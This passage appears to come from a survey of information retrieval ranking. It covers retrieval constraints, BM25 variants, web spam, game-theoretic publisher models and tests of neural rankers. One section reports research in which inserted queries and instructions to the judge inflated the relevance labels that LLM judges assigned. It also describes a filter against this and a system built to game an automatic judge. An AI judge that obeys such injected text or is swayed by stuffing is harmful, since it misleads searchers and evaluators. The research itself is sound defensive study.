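| Amplify the differences in length | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.811 | 0.739 |

One test made all documents equally long, so length normalization had no effect. BM25's performance fell the most, which suggests that it had been gaining the most from length normalization. Pivoted normalization handled larger differences in length best, an advantage that the constraints had not revealed.

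Fang and colleagues treat the first alteration as a test of LNC2, under which copying a document's text must not lower its score, but the connection is loose. Copying every document K times multiplies all word counts by K but leaves each length unchanged relative to the average, so it affects BM25's ranking exactly as dividing k1 by K would. In the Dirichlet prior method, it is equivalent to dividing μ by K. The Dirichlet method's poor result may therefore only confirm that a small μ works badly.

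A second version of the test, which copied only the relevant documents, matches the constraint more closely. If a formula satisfies LNC2, these documents should keep their rank or rise. BM25's ratio was 2.09, so its MAP roughly doubled on average. The ratio for pivoted normalization was 0.17, because the relevant documents fell in the ranking as they got longer. Algebraic analysis had already identified this weakness, and the test showed how severe it could be.

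Fang and colleagues also used the experiments to separate possible causes of a drop in performance. On TREC-7, they kept adding occurrences of one query word to every document that already contained it. Beyond about 1,000 additions, the Dirichlet method's MAP fell much faster than that of the other formulas. The method might have been penalizing relevant documents for their extra length or rewarding irrelevant ones for the repetition. The steep drop remained when they made all the documents the same length, so repetition was the more likely cause. Tests like this need no algebra, which became important when researchers built diagnostic datasets for neural rankers.

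Fang and colleagues then used the results to repair pivoted normalization and the Dirichlet method. They weakened the length penalty by raising it to the power of 0.7, and they replaced each formula's treatment of repeated words with a mixture of two treatments. They tested the changes on two news collections, Robust04 and Robust05, with the other constants at their usual defaults. MAP for pivoted normalization rose from 0.222 to 0.244 on Robust04 and from 0.170 to 0.193 on Robust05. The Dirichlet method gained 0.004 on each.

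The larger gains were due in large part to a poor default. With the best slope for Robust05, the old pivoted formula scored 0.200, more than the repaired formula scored at its defaults. When Fang and colleagues tuned both versions, the repair added 0.010 on Robust04 and 0.004 on Robust05. Only Robust05 was a fully independent test. Fang and colleagues present both collections as new data, but they had used the TREC-7 and TREC-8 queries to design the repairs, and Na lists those queries as part of Robust04.

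They did not repair BM25, because its treatment of word counts and its treatment of length are hard to separate.

### A floor under the score for long documents

With the new IDF, BM25 satisfied all seven constraints. Lv and Zhai (2011), in *Lower-Bounding Term Frequency Normalization*, found a fault by checking which documents it retrieved. They grouped 1.7 million web pages by length and compared how often BM25 retrieved pages of each length with how often such pages were relevant. BM25 retrieved very long pages much less often than their relevance warranted.

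This happens because the amount a query word adds to a document's score shrinks towards zero as the document grows. With k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, one occurrence in a document of average length adds the word's IDF. In a document 50 times as long, it adds less than 5% of that, so the document scores almost as if the word were absent. Lv and Zhai proposed two constraints to prevent this.

| Constraint | Conditions | Requirement |
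|---|---|---|
| LB1 | f(d1) = f(d2) for some query. A new word then joins the query. d2 contains it and d1 does not. | For the new query, f(d2) > f(d1) |
| LB2 | The query contains two equally rare words, w1 and w2. Both documents contain w1, neither contains w2, and f(d1) = f(d2). One word outside the query is then replaced in each document, by w1 in d1 and by w2 in d2. | f(d2) > f(d1) |

BM25 always satisfies LB1, because a word adds to a document's score if it is present and adds nothing if it is missing. The Dirichlet prior method can violate LB1, because it lowers a long document's score even for words the document doesn't contain. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of a collection, the average document is 500 words long, and μ = 2,000. By Lv and Zhai's formula, a document longer than 1,750 words that contains the word once then scores lower for it than an average-length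 document without it.

Under LB2, the first occurrence of a query word is worth more than a repeat of one the document already contains. Lv and Zhai's example is the query "computer virus". If two documents tie because both mention "computer", the one that gains "virus" should beat the one that gains another "computer".

BM25 satisfies LB2 only up to a certain document length. Suppose the first document is of average length and contains "computer" once. In units of the word's IDF, a second occurrence adds

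2(k1 + 1) / (k1 + 2) − 1 = k1 / (k1 + 2)

which is 0.375 when k1 = 1.2. In a document L times the average length, the first occurrence of "virus" adds

(k1 + 1) / (k1 × (1 − b + b × L) + 1)

This is the larger of the two amounts only if

L < 1 + (2 × k1 + 2) / (k1² × b)

With k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, BM25 can violate LB2 for documents more than about 5.07 times the average length. For example, a document nine times the average length that contains "computer" seven times ties with an average-length document that contains it once. Adding "virus" to the long document raises its score by 0.23, while adding a second "computer" to the short one raises its score by 0.375, so the short document ranks higher even though it never mentions viruses.

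Lv and Zhai's repair, BM25+, adds a fixed bonus, δ, for each query word that a document contains:

IDF × (BM25's usual weight without the IDF + δ)

The bonus does not depend on length, so a match adds at least that much to the score of any document. If δ is at least k1 / (k1 + 2), or 0.375 in the example, BM25+ satisfies LB2 for documents of any length. It also satisfies every earlier constraint that BM25 satisfied. Lv and Zhai recommend δ = 1 as a default.

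They tested BM25+ on three web collections and one collection of news articles. They tuned the constants on one half of the queries and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. The table shows mean average precision (MAP).

| Collection | Short queries, BM25 | Short queries, BM25+ | Verbose queries, BM25 | Verbose queries, BM25+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WT10G (web) | 0.1879 | 0.1962 | 0.1745 | 0.1850 |
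| WT2G (web) | 0.3104 | 0.3172 | 0.2484 | 0.2624 |
| Terabyte (web) | 0.2931 | 0.3004 | 0.2234 | 0.2336 |
| Robust04 (news) | 0.2544 | 0.2553 | 0.2260 | 0.2274 |

All six gains on the web collections were statistically significant, but the two on Robust04, the news collection, were not. This fits the explanation, because document lengths vary about twice as much, relative to the average, in the web collections as in Robust04. The larger gains on verbose queries also fit, because those queries work best with higher values of k1 and b, which lower the document length at which BM25 violates LB2. At the best settings for WT10G, that length is about 14 times the average for short queries and 3.5 times the average for verbose ones.

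The gains matter less to someone who reads only the first page of results, because the share of relevant documents in the top ten changed by at most 0.014. For short queries on Terabyte, it fell by 0.010.

Lv and Zhai added similar bonuses to three other formulas. On verbose queries, the Dirichlet method and PL2 improved by about 0.01 to 0.02, even on news. Pivoted normalization barely changed. Lv and Zhai had expected this because its best slopes are so small that it seldom violates LB2. But its only significant gains were for short queries on WT2G and Robust04. At the best slopes for those queries, it violates LB2 only for documents at least 19 times the average length, so the constraint probably doesn't explain the gains.

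### Did the gains last?

In 2014, Trotman, Puurula and Burgess compared nine recent ranking functions, including BM25 and BM25+, in *Improvements to BM25 and Language Models Examined*. They tuned all nine on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then tested them on a later set from the same series and on nine TREC collections. They found very little difference between the tuned functions.

Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*, similarly found no significant differences among eight variants of BM25 on any of three news collections. They used the same index for every variant, so only the formula differed. BM25+ and the original formula both scored 0.2526 on Robust04, but on a New York Times collection BM25+ scored 0.1931 and the original 0.2094. That loss wasn't significant, though it is larger than any of the gains in Lv and Zhai's table. Kamphuis and colleagues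 observe that routine choices, such as which common words to remove, often make more difference than the choice of variant.

These results are consistent with those of Lv and Zhai, who also found no significant gain for BM25+ on news. Kamphuis and colleagues did not test web pages. They also fixed k1 at 0.9 and b at 0.4, and at those values BM25 violates LB2 only for documents more than 12.7 times the average length. A bonus of 1 is over three times what LB2 requires at those values, but in a collection with few very long documents it has few violations to correct. Their statistical test also adjusts for comparisons among all eight variants, which makes a small difference between two of them harder to detect.

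Na retested BM25+ on web pages, with tuned constants. The collections were Robust04, WT10G and GOV2, which Lv and Zhai call Terabyte. BM25+ significantly outperformed BM25 in seven of nine combinations of collection and query type. The two exceptions were the verbose query types on WT10G, where Lv and Zhai had found one of their larger gains. The gains were between 0.005 and 0.008 on GOV2 and at most 0.003 on Robust04. The Dirichlet version, which had improved significantly in most of Lv and Zhai's tests, did so in only one of Na's nine.

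Two groups have found that the bonus gives BM25 a small gain on web pages. On news, the gain is too small to matter. The original BM25 also did as well as the others in the 2020 comparison despite its negative IDF, which illustrates that a violation does harm only when the queries and documents trigger it.

### Formulas that break the length constraints

Na's main purpose was to question how formulas treat length. Na used Robertson and Zaragoza's distinction between verbosity and scope to argue that a formula should penalize verbosity strictly and scope only lightly. LNC1 and LNC2 don't distinguish between the two.

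Na estimates a document's scope, for instance by its number of distinct words, and defines verbosity as length divided by scope. The method divides every word count by the verbosity and applies an existing formula such as BM25. Take a 100-word document with 20 distinct words, in which the query word occurs ten times. Its verbosity is 5, so the ten occurrences count as two. Adding ten new words, each different, lowers the verbosity to 3.7, and the occurrences then count as 2.7. The document's score can therefore rise even though none of the new words is in the query, which violates LNC1.

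Appending a copy of a document to itself doubles its verbosity and leaves its score unchanged, so Na's method still satisfies LNC2 as Fang and colleagues wrote it. Na also considered a broader version, in which the query word counts and the document length grow by the same factor but the rest of the text may change. The method violates this version when the longer document has a narrower scope than the original.

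When Na estimated a document's scope from how evenly it uses its different words, the method significantly improved BM25's MAP in all nine combinations of collection and query type, by 0.003 to 0.013. Na also tried versions that estimate scope from length alone. These satisfy LNC1, LNC2 and TF-LNC for ordinary content words, but in every combination they all scored lower than the first version, which breaks LNC1.

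This is direct evidence against the claim that every reasonable ranking function must satisfy LNC1. The constraint is sensible when the added words are meaningless, but in ordinary documents extra words often mean the author has more to say.

### Formulas bred by computers

People wrote the constraints and most of the formulas used to test them, often with the same ideas in mind, so formulas found by a computer offer a more independent check. In genetic programming, a computer generates many candidate formulas, keeps those that rank documents best on training queries, and recombines them over many generations.

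Cummins and O'Riordan compared BM25 with four formulas that different groups had bred in this way. They ranked the five by how well each satisfied the constraints, then measured MAP on news and medical collections. The top-ranked formula had the best results overall, and BM25, ranked second, usually came next. The last-ranked formula reached a MAP of 0.27 on short queries over Financial Times articles but only 0.08 on long ones. The third-ranked formula was an exception and usually did far worse than the fourth. Its makers had bred it on only 1,239 documents.

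Cummins and O'Riordan's own formula won 11 of 13 tests against BM25 with its default constants. By results they report separately, it would have won 8 of the 13 against BM25 with the best of eight values of b. The search process that produced the formula was not instructed to follow the constraints, so the formula's agreement with them is some evidence that they describe good ranking. The agreement did not come entirely from the automated search, however, because Cummins and O'Riordan evolved the formula's parts separately and wrote one by hand to imitate an evolved version.

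The formula also led them to a new constraint, which no other formula in the comparison satisfied. BM25 adjusts word counts with a factor that grows linearly with document length. They argued that the factor should grow more slowly, because a document's range of topics grows more slowly than its length. They replaced it with the square root of the relative length, which removed the need to tune the parameter b. The new version came close to the best-tuned BM25 on most tests and beat it on a few, but trailed it by about 0.02 on long queries over two of the news collections.

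*Exploring the Space of IR Functions* sets out a grammar that generates formulas by combining term frequency and document frequency through basic operations such as addition, logarithms and square roots. A program discards the formulas that make no mathematical sense or violate the constraints, and researchers test the rest. Because the program applies the constraints together, these tests can't show which constraint is useful. Goswami, Gaussier and Amini (2015) therefore studied each constraint separately in *Study of Heuristic IR Constraints Under Function Discovery Framework*, with two ways of adjusting term frequency. They also included a group of constraints that the earlier study had left out.

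### Where the constraints stood by 2020

| Constraint | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TFC1: more occurrences of a query word raise the score | Held up | Repairing violations in BM25 and PL2 restored their results on verbose queries |
| TDC: favour the rarer word | Rewritten | A convincing counterexample, but no experiment comparing the two versions |
| LNC1: words outside the query never raise the score | In doubt | Formulas that break it when a document covers more ground beat tuned BM25 |
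| LNC2: copying a document's text never lowers its score | Useful as a rough guide | It predicted that large slopes would fail, but the best slopes still violate it for some documents |
| TF-LNC: adding a query word raises the score | Held up only for one-word queries | Efficient formulas break the version for longer queries |
| LB2: a first occurrence of one word beats a repeat of another | Held up on web pages | Small gains for BM25+ in two studies, with little or no gain on news |
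| Proximity: favour query words that stand close together | Held up, tested indirectly | A formula that counts nearby query words won in all nine comparisons |

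## How publishers gamed ranking functions, 1990s to 2026

The constraints suit documents whose authors never thought about the ranking function. In such a collection, a page that uses "cobra" ten times is probably more about cobras than an equally long page that uses the word once, so TFC1 reasonably requires a higher score for the first page. But many web authors want a high rank because it brings customers or advertising money. An author who knows that repetition raises the score can add "cobra" nine times without adding any information about cobras.

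Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, conclude that TFC1 does not suit a collection whose authors compete for rank. Extra occurrences of a query word should not necessarily raise a page's score, because they may come from strategic editing. Kurland and Tennenholtz don't propose a replacement constraint, but they suggest adding a category to the statistical model behind BM25 for words added to gain rank. They acknowledge that it is difficult to estimate how many occurrences belong in that category.

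### What repetition buys

How much a page gains from repeating a word depends on the ranking formula. With k1 = 1.2 and a page of average length, BM25 multiplies a word's IDF by 2.2 × TF / (TF + 1.2). The table compares this factor with a score that grows in proportion to TF.

| Occurrences of the query word | Proportional score | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.96 |
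| 100 | 100 | 2.17 |
| Upper limit | None | 2.20 |

Going from one occurrence to 100 multiplies the proportional score by 100 but only slightly more than doubles the BM25 score. The last 90 occurrences add 0.21 times the IDF. BM25's resistance to repetition comes from diminishing returns, which TFC2 requires, and hardly at all from length normalization. If the average page has 500 words and an author adds the word 99 more times to a page of that length, making it 599 words long, the BM25 factor is still 2.17. BM25's designers chose the curve to match a theory of ordinary text, so this resistance was a side effect.

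Repeating a query word still raises a page's score slightly, enough to rank it above an otherwise equal page. But because returns diminish, adding a different query word is more attractive. One mention of a second, equally rare query word adds 1.00 times the IDF, nearly as much as repeating the first word 99 more times, which adds 1.17. An author can therefore try to match many different queries by covering as many words as possible. BM25 discourages this through length normalization. With b = 0.75, a single mention on a page ten times the average length adds only 0.21 times the IDF.

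BM25+, which Lv and Zhai designed to give long documents fair credit, weakens that defence. Its default bonus raises the score for the same mention on the long page from 0.21 to 1.21 times the IDF, and for a mention on an average page from 1 to 2 times. For each matching word, the long page now scores about three-fifths as much as the average page, up from about a fifth. Lv and Zhai measured the benefits of the bonus on fixed collections, where no author could change a page in response.

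### Spam in words and links

With help from experts at a major search engine, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina catalogued the methods publishers used to spam search engines in *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005). They defined spamming as any deliberate action meant to give a page a better score than its true value justifies. They wrote that stuffing a page's text with keywords is almost as old as search engines.

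They describe two aims that match the calculation above. Some spammers repeat a few words to rank highly for particular queries, and others include a huge number of unrelated words, sometimes entire dictionaries, to match as many queries as possible. The second method works best for rare words, because when only a couple of pages are relevant to a query, even a page with a very low score can appear near the top. Spammers also mix their chosen words into copied text, which makes simple repetition harder to detect, and hide the additions from human readers.

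Search engines responded partly by giving up signals that authors could easily abuse. Web pages can carry hidden keywords that describe their content to software. Spammers added so many that by 2005 search engines gave these keywords little weight or ignored them, and honest authors lost a way to describe their pages.

Links seemed harder to abuse, because an author controls the words on a page but not whether other people link to it. PageRank, a method published in 1998, treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. A search engine can combine this measure with a score for how well the page's words match the query.

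Spammers then manufactured links by setting up groups of sites that linked to one another, posting links in blog comments, and buying expired web addresses to which other sites still linked. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina explain why large networks of sites worked. The total PageRank of a group of pages is a fixed amount for every page, plus what arrives through links from outside, minus what leaves through links to other sites and what is lost at pages with no outgoing links. A spammer can therefore raise the total by creating more pages. Creating enough pages had once cost too much to be worthwhile, but the price of web addresses and hosting had fallen steeply.

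The available counts suggest that spam was common, even among pages with high PageRank. Researchers classified 6.9% and 8.1% of pages as spam in two samples from 2002 and 2003, and 18% of sites in a third sample of 748. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimate from these studies that 10% to 15% of web content was spam. The 18% is a poor guide to the whole web because the researchers divided sites into 20 groups by PageRank and drew equally from each, although the top group contained 86 sites and the bottom group 5 million. Spam made up almost 20% of the sample from the second-highest group and nearly half of the samples from two middle groups. Each group contributed at most 50 sites, so these figures are rough, but ranking pages by their links clearly had not kept spammers out.

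Search engines also used automatic detectors and human editors to find spam and remove it from their indexes. One method followed links outward from reputable pages, which seldom link to spam. Developers of learned ranking functions added spam classifiers and measures of document quality. Kurland and Tennenholtz point out that an author can still add a few query words without making a page bad enough to count as spam.

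Publishing rules against spam also required deciding what counted as spam. The Open Directory Project, a web directory run by human editors, listed the techniques it counted as spamming. Some firms that help publishers improve their rank used a much narrower definition, under which only raising a page's rank for queries unrelated to its topic was spam. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's definition is broader, but it depends on a page's "true value", which no program can determine from the text, and in this respect it resembles a principle more than a constraint.

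### Losses without spam

Ranking can also make a collection worse even when every author writes honest, readable pages. Most ranking functions rest on the probability ranking principle, which Robertson stated in 1977: a search engine serves its user best by listing documents in order of how likely they are to be relevant. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) proved that this ordering can stop being the best policy when authors respond to the rankings.

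In their simplest model, two publishers each choose a topic, and a publisher earns 1 for each query on which its page ranks first and is relevant. The user gains the same amount. Suppose two-thirds of queries are about flu and one-third are about measles. If both publishers write about flu, each ranks first for half of the flu queries and earns 1/3 per query on average. Switching to measles would also earn 1/3, so neither has a reason to switch. Users then gain an average of 2/3 per query, because nobody answers the measles queries. They would gain 1 per query if the publishers split the topics.

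The price of anarchy, the ratio of the best possible total to the worst stable one, is 1.5 here. Ben Basat and colleagues show that when each page covers one topic and all publishers write equally well, no ranking function can achieve a ratio below 1.5 on this mix of queries. The principle is therefore still optimal by this measure.

The probability ranking principle stops being optimal when a page can cover both topics. Suppose a reader gets 0.9 from a combined page, slightly less than from a page devoted to the right topic. Under the principle, a page only about flu always beats a combined page on flu queries. A publisher who switches from flu to a combined page wins only the measles queries and earns 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30, which is less than the 1/3 from staying. Both publishers can again settle on flu, for a total of 0.67.

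Now suppose the search engine sometimes breaks the principle. Whenever a combined page competes with a flu page on a flu query, it puts the combined page first 40% of the time. Against a rival who writes only about flu, a combined page now earns

0.9 × (0.4 × 2/3 + 1/3) = 0.54

which is better than 1/3. The rival then has to choose between keeping the flu page, which earns 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.40, and writing a combined page too, which earns 0.45. Both publishers end up with combined pages, and the total value rises to 0.90. With no flu-only page left, the search engine never has to place a worse page above a better one. The random rule has changed what people write, and in the stable outcome no reader receives a result that the rule made worse.

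The benefit of randomization depends on how useful combined pages are. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that as the value of a combined page approaches 1, randomization can bring the total arbitrarily close to the best possible. If that value is 1/3 or less, no ranking function can guarantee a price of anarchy below 1.5. They also show that when publishers write better on some topics than on others, the price of anarchy under the principle can come arbitrarily close to 2. With two such publishers, tossing a coin between pages of similar quality lowers that limit to 1.683.

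These results come from a simplified model in which the search engine judges relevance perfectly, users look only at the top result, and publishers want what users want. Real publishers often want something else, such as clicks on advertisements, so the model leaves out a major source of harm. It still shows that harm can arise without deception or errors in judging relevance. *The Search for Stability* (2023) gives a case with two publishers in which the principle leads to no stable pair of documents, so at least one publisher can always gain by changing its document.

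Like the principle, the retrieval constraints don't account for how authors respond to a ranking function. They compare only documents that already exist, as does mean average precision (MAP). A ranking function could satisfy every constraint and score highest on every test on today's collection, yet still give authors a reason to delete the only good page on measles.

### Competitions between students

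In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) ran a competition to test how people respond to rankings. Fifty-two students wrote documents of up to 150 words for 31 queries, usually with five students competing on each query. After each of the eight rounds, the students saw the ranked documents and could edit their own, and good ranks improved their course grades. They did not know how the ranking function worked. It was a learned function that combined measures of query matching and document quality, and it penalized documents that human annotators had marked as keyword-stuffed.

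Students who lost made their documents more like the winners'. Raifer and colleagues tracked documents that lost at least four rounds in a row before winning, and measured five properties, such as the share of the query's words in each document. On all five, the losing documents' values moved towards those of the previous winners, whether they had started higher or lower. In general, documents gained more of the query's words, and their vocabulary often became more repetitive.

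Copying the winner is a reasonable strategy for someone who can see only past rankings. Suppose the score rises with some property up to a best value and then falls. If the winner has more of that property than the loser, any value between theirs must score higher than the loser's. The competition's ranking function was more complicated than this, but the students had no way of knowing that.

The tracked documents all won eventually, so they cannot be used to measure how often copying failed. For their second analysis, which is better evidence, Raifer and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which of the previous round's losers would win next, using 15 measures of how each document had changed and how close it was to the last winner. The best classifier labelled 87.8% of documents correctly, compared with 75.3% for predicting that every document would lose. Adding query words was associated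 with winning even when the previous winner hadn't used those words. Authors therefore had a reason to add them, even though human annotators enforced a penalty for doing so blatantly.

It is less certain how far this applies to the web, where publishers are not students writing very short texts for grades. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) reports that changes to real web pages resembled the strategies in such competitions, but has no direct evidence that publishers were trying to improve their rank. If publishers do copy winners, they could spread false information as well as repetitive wording. Kurland and Tennenholtz warn that others could imitate a highly ranked page even if its information is false.

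### Stuffed text and language-model judges

Researchers and search companies increasingly use large language models (LLMs) to judge relevance. These models process whole passages instead of counting words, so they might ignore a query pasted into unrelated text. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues tested nine models that were current in early 2024 in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025). They altered documents in ways that should not affect relevance and checked whether the scores changed, as Fang and colleagues had done with ranking formulas.

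In one test, researchers made a 100-word passage of random words for each of 53 queries and inserted the query into it. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant", the top grade on a scale from 0 to 3. It made fewer such errors with two more detailed prompts. GPT-4o, a newer model, was highly resistant to inserted queries, particularly when the surrounding text was random.

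All the models did worse on real passages. Alaofi and colleagues took passages that both a human judge and the model had marked as irrelevant, then added the query or its individual words. GPT-4 often raised the grade of these passages, though usually only to 1, "related". A cruder trick, adding a statement that the passage contained the exact answer, failed on most of the larger models.

Agreement with human judges, the usual measure of a judge's quality, did not reveal the full extent of this weakness. GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as well as they agree with one another, yet with the basic prompt it called 53% of ordinary passages relevant, compared with 33% for the human judges, and only 56% of its "relevant" labels were correct. Across models and prompts, higher agreement with humans tended to accompany fewer errors on stuffed passages, but the correlation was only moderately strong,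 at −0.68. Alaofi and colleagues note that human judges can also be swayed by matching words.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in four newer, small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When limited to the labels "relevant" and "non-relevant", the models rated between 19% and 45% of passages too highly and at most 11% too low. Their confidence was about the same for false "relevant" labels as for correct ones, so a search engine could not catch the errors by discarding uncertain judgments. Expanding a passage without changing its meaning tended to raise its label if the original rating was low, which would reward padding.

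Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested two larger open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*. The table shows how often each model overestimated relevance when the researchers inserted English text.

| Inserted text | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 26% |
| The query | 27% | 38% |
| An instruction to the judge | 69% | 54% |

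Vo and colleagues also give lower figures for unaltered passages, 19% and 23%, without explaining the difference. The increases hold under either set of figures, though the effect of the query on GPT-OSS-20B is small.

Inserting the query in another language also worked. A Vietnamese version raised GPT-OSS-20B's error rate to 31%, more than the English version did. Under BM25, Vietnamese words that don't occur in an English query would not raise a page's score. An LLM can match meaning across languages, which helps people find documents in other languages but also lets authors stuff a page without using any of the searcher's words.

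Inserted instructions did more damage than inserted queries but were easier to remove. Vo and colleagues used a filter in which an LLM looks for inserted text and deletes it before judging. This brought errors from instructions close to their normal level in every language. The filter usually left inserted queries alone because the model did not recognize them as an attack, since a page about measles should contain the word "measles". When they told the filter to look for queries as well, it removed nearly all exact copies but missed some reworded ones. Natural-looking text that did not answer the query was even harder to filter, and left Qwen3-32B with an error rate of up to 35%. The filter also sometimes deleted legitimate content.

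People who build search systems can exploit an LLM judge too. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes an entry in a 2024 TREC competition designed to score well with a publicly known automatic judge. The entry came fifth under automatic judging and 28th under human judging. Balog and colleagues compare this danger to reward hacking, in which a system in training finds a way to score highly without doing the task. Their own experiments also showed that LLM judges favour LLM-based rankers, so a system may gain an advantage even if nobody intends to cheat.

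### Writing for AI search

AI search systems retrieve passages and have an LLM write an answer from them, often with citations. A publisher therefore needs the system to retrieve its page and the model to use it. The experiments on relevance judges mainly concern retrieval, since a system that uses such a judge to select passages could admit stuffed ones. Vo and colleagues did not measure whether inflated labels change the final answers, but they cite earlier experiments by Cuconasu and colleagues in which distracting passages made such answers considerably worse.

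Publishers can now also produce and revise text much more cheaply. Balog and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2024, LLMs had helped write up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases, though the estimate doesn't measure how much of that text was meant to rank higher. They also cite research in which neural retrieval systems ranked LLM-written text above human writing. If this is generally true, publishers have a reason to rewrite pages with an LLM even when the content stays the same. Balog and colleagues tested LLM judges and found no evidence of a similar bias, but they describe their study as preliminary.

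## Neural and LLM rankers that break the constraints, 2019 to 2026

Fang and colleagues could check BM25 with a few lines of algebra because a builder sets only two constants. A neural ranker is also a formula, but training sets millions of constants. DistilBERT, a small language model that researchers have trained to rank documents, has 66 million. Nobody can rearrange an expression of that size to find out whether adding another "cobra" to a page always raises its score.

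In *An Axiomatic Approach to Diagnosing Neural IR Models* (2019), Rennings, Moraes and Hauff tested whether rankers satisfy constraints instead of trying to prove it. They built diagnostic datasets of cases in which a constraint determines which document should score higher, then measured the fraction of cases a ranker ordered correctly. Random guessing would get about 0.5. The test needs no relevance judgments, because the constraint determines the correct order, and the same cases work for any ranker that produces scores. Unlike a proof, a good result applies only to the cases in the dataset.

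### Fitting TFC1 to real documents

TFC1 applies to a one-word query and two documents of exactly equal length. Rennings and colleagues found no cases where TFC1, or any of the three other constraints they chose, applied in WikiPassageQA, a set of 4,154 questions about Wikipedia articles split into six-sentence passages. The questions average 9.5 words, and real passages seldom match in length.

They therefore relaxed TFC1. They treated all six-sentence passages as similar enough in length and allowed queries of any number of words. At first they required the favoured passage to contain every query word more often than the other passage did, which left only six cases. They then required

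c(w, d1) ≥ c(w, d2) for every query word w, with at least one count strictly higher

and found about 3.5 million. For the query "granite weathering", a passage that contains "granite" three times and "weathering" once should beat one that contains "granite" twice and "weathering" once. If the second passage contained "weathering" twice, the pair would not qualify.

They relaxed TFC2 and M-TDC in the same way. M-TDC is the weaker version of TDC that Shi and colleagues had proposed. For LNC2 they made their own cases by joining two to four copies of a passage. The table shows the share of cases that each ranker ordered correctly. Query likelihood is another name for the Dirichlet prior method. The last four rankers are neural.

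| Ranker | MAP | TFC1 | TFC2 | M-TDC | LNC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Query likelihood | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Duet | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| DRMM | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| aNMM | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The neural rankers did worst on copied text. Adding copied passages to their training data helped, but no ranker reached 0.5. Across the six rankers, average agreement with the constraints correlated with MAP at 0.44, which is not significant with so few rankers. The best ranker, aNMM, agreed with all four constraints less often than query likelihood did.

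BM25's results show that a ranker can satisfy a constraint and still fail a quarter of its diagnostic dataset. By algebra, BM25 satisfies TFC1 whenever the word's IDF is positive, yet it scored 0.73, below three of the neural rankers. Rennings and colleagues suggest that the relaxed length condition lowered the score. That can't explain BM25's 0.80 on LNC2, where the cases are exact copies and BM25 should again be right every time if the IDF is positive. Some detail of the set-up, such as the treatment of very common words, must account for it.

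### A BERT ranker and nine constraints

These early neural rankers barely beat the old formulas, so their violations could simply have been faults. That changed with BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT represents each word according to the words around it, so "python" has different representations on pages about snakes and pages about programming.

In *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics* (2020), Câmara and Hauff trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on about 367,000 web queries. They then used it to reorder the top 100 documents that query likelihood had found for each test query. They scored the rankings with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. DistilBERT scored 0.363, almost 40% higher than query likelihood's 0.263.

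They then tested both rankers on nine constraints. For TFC1 they kept the same condition on query words but allowed the documents to differ in length by no more than ten words. The last column of the table covers the cases that contained a relevant document, and shows how often human judges also rated the document that the constraint favours as the better one.

| Constraint | Query likelihood | DistilBERT | Agreement with judges |
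|---|---|---|---|
| TFC1: more query words | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| TFC2: diminishing returns | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.29 (17 cases) |
| M-TDC: favour rarer words | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.82 (11 cases) |
| LNC1: no gain from words outside the query | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LNC2: no loss from copying the text | 1.00 | 0.00 | Not applicable |
| TP: query words close together | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| STMC1: words related to the query | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
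| STMC2: exact matches count at least as much as related words | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| STMC3: words related to different query words | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

The paper's text gives 6% for DistilBERT on LNC2, not zero, but either figure means the ranker did nearly the opposite of what the constraint requires. On most of the other constraints, it performed close to chance. Câmara and Hauff concluded that it followed none of the nine constraints. That is slightly too strong for TFC1, which it followed in 61% of 119,690 cases, well above chance.

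They had expected DistilBERT to do well on the three constraints about meaning (STMC1 to STMC3), because these don't depend only on exact matches. It didn't, but when they looked at queries that share few words with the relevant document, it clearly outperformed query likelihood. The mismatch may come from how they measured similarity, which was with an older method that gives each word a single fixed representation, so "Python" is treated the same in every context. The ranker may have used a better measure of similarity than the test did.

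### Are the constraints wrong, or the tests?

Câmara and Hauff argued that the existing constraints don't suit BERT and that the field needs different ones. Their results could instead mean that the relaxed tests are invalid because the documents differ in ways the constraint doesn't cover, or that the constraints hold only when everything else is equal, which is never the case in a real collection.

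Good evidence suggests that the test for at least one constraint, LNC1, was at fault. Query likelihood satisfies LNC1 by algebra, since an extra non-query word only makes the document longer, yet it scored 0.50. Câmara and Hauff's condition requires some non-query word to occur exactly once more in the second document, but lets all other non-query words vary freely. Two real documents can easily meet this condition in both directions, because each has words that the other lacks. The test then requires each document to score at least as high as the other. Almost any ranker therefore gets half the cases right, which makes DistilBERT's result on LNC1 uninformative.

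TFC1 has a milder problem. Only 1.2% of its cases contain a relevant document, so the test mostly measures how a ranker orders two irrelevant documents. In the few cases with a relevant document, the order TFC1 requires was correct 91% of the time. Câmara and Hauff don't report how DistilBERT did on those cases, which matter most to a searcher.

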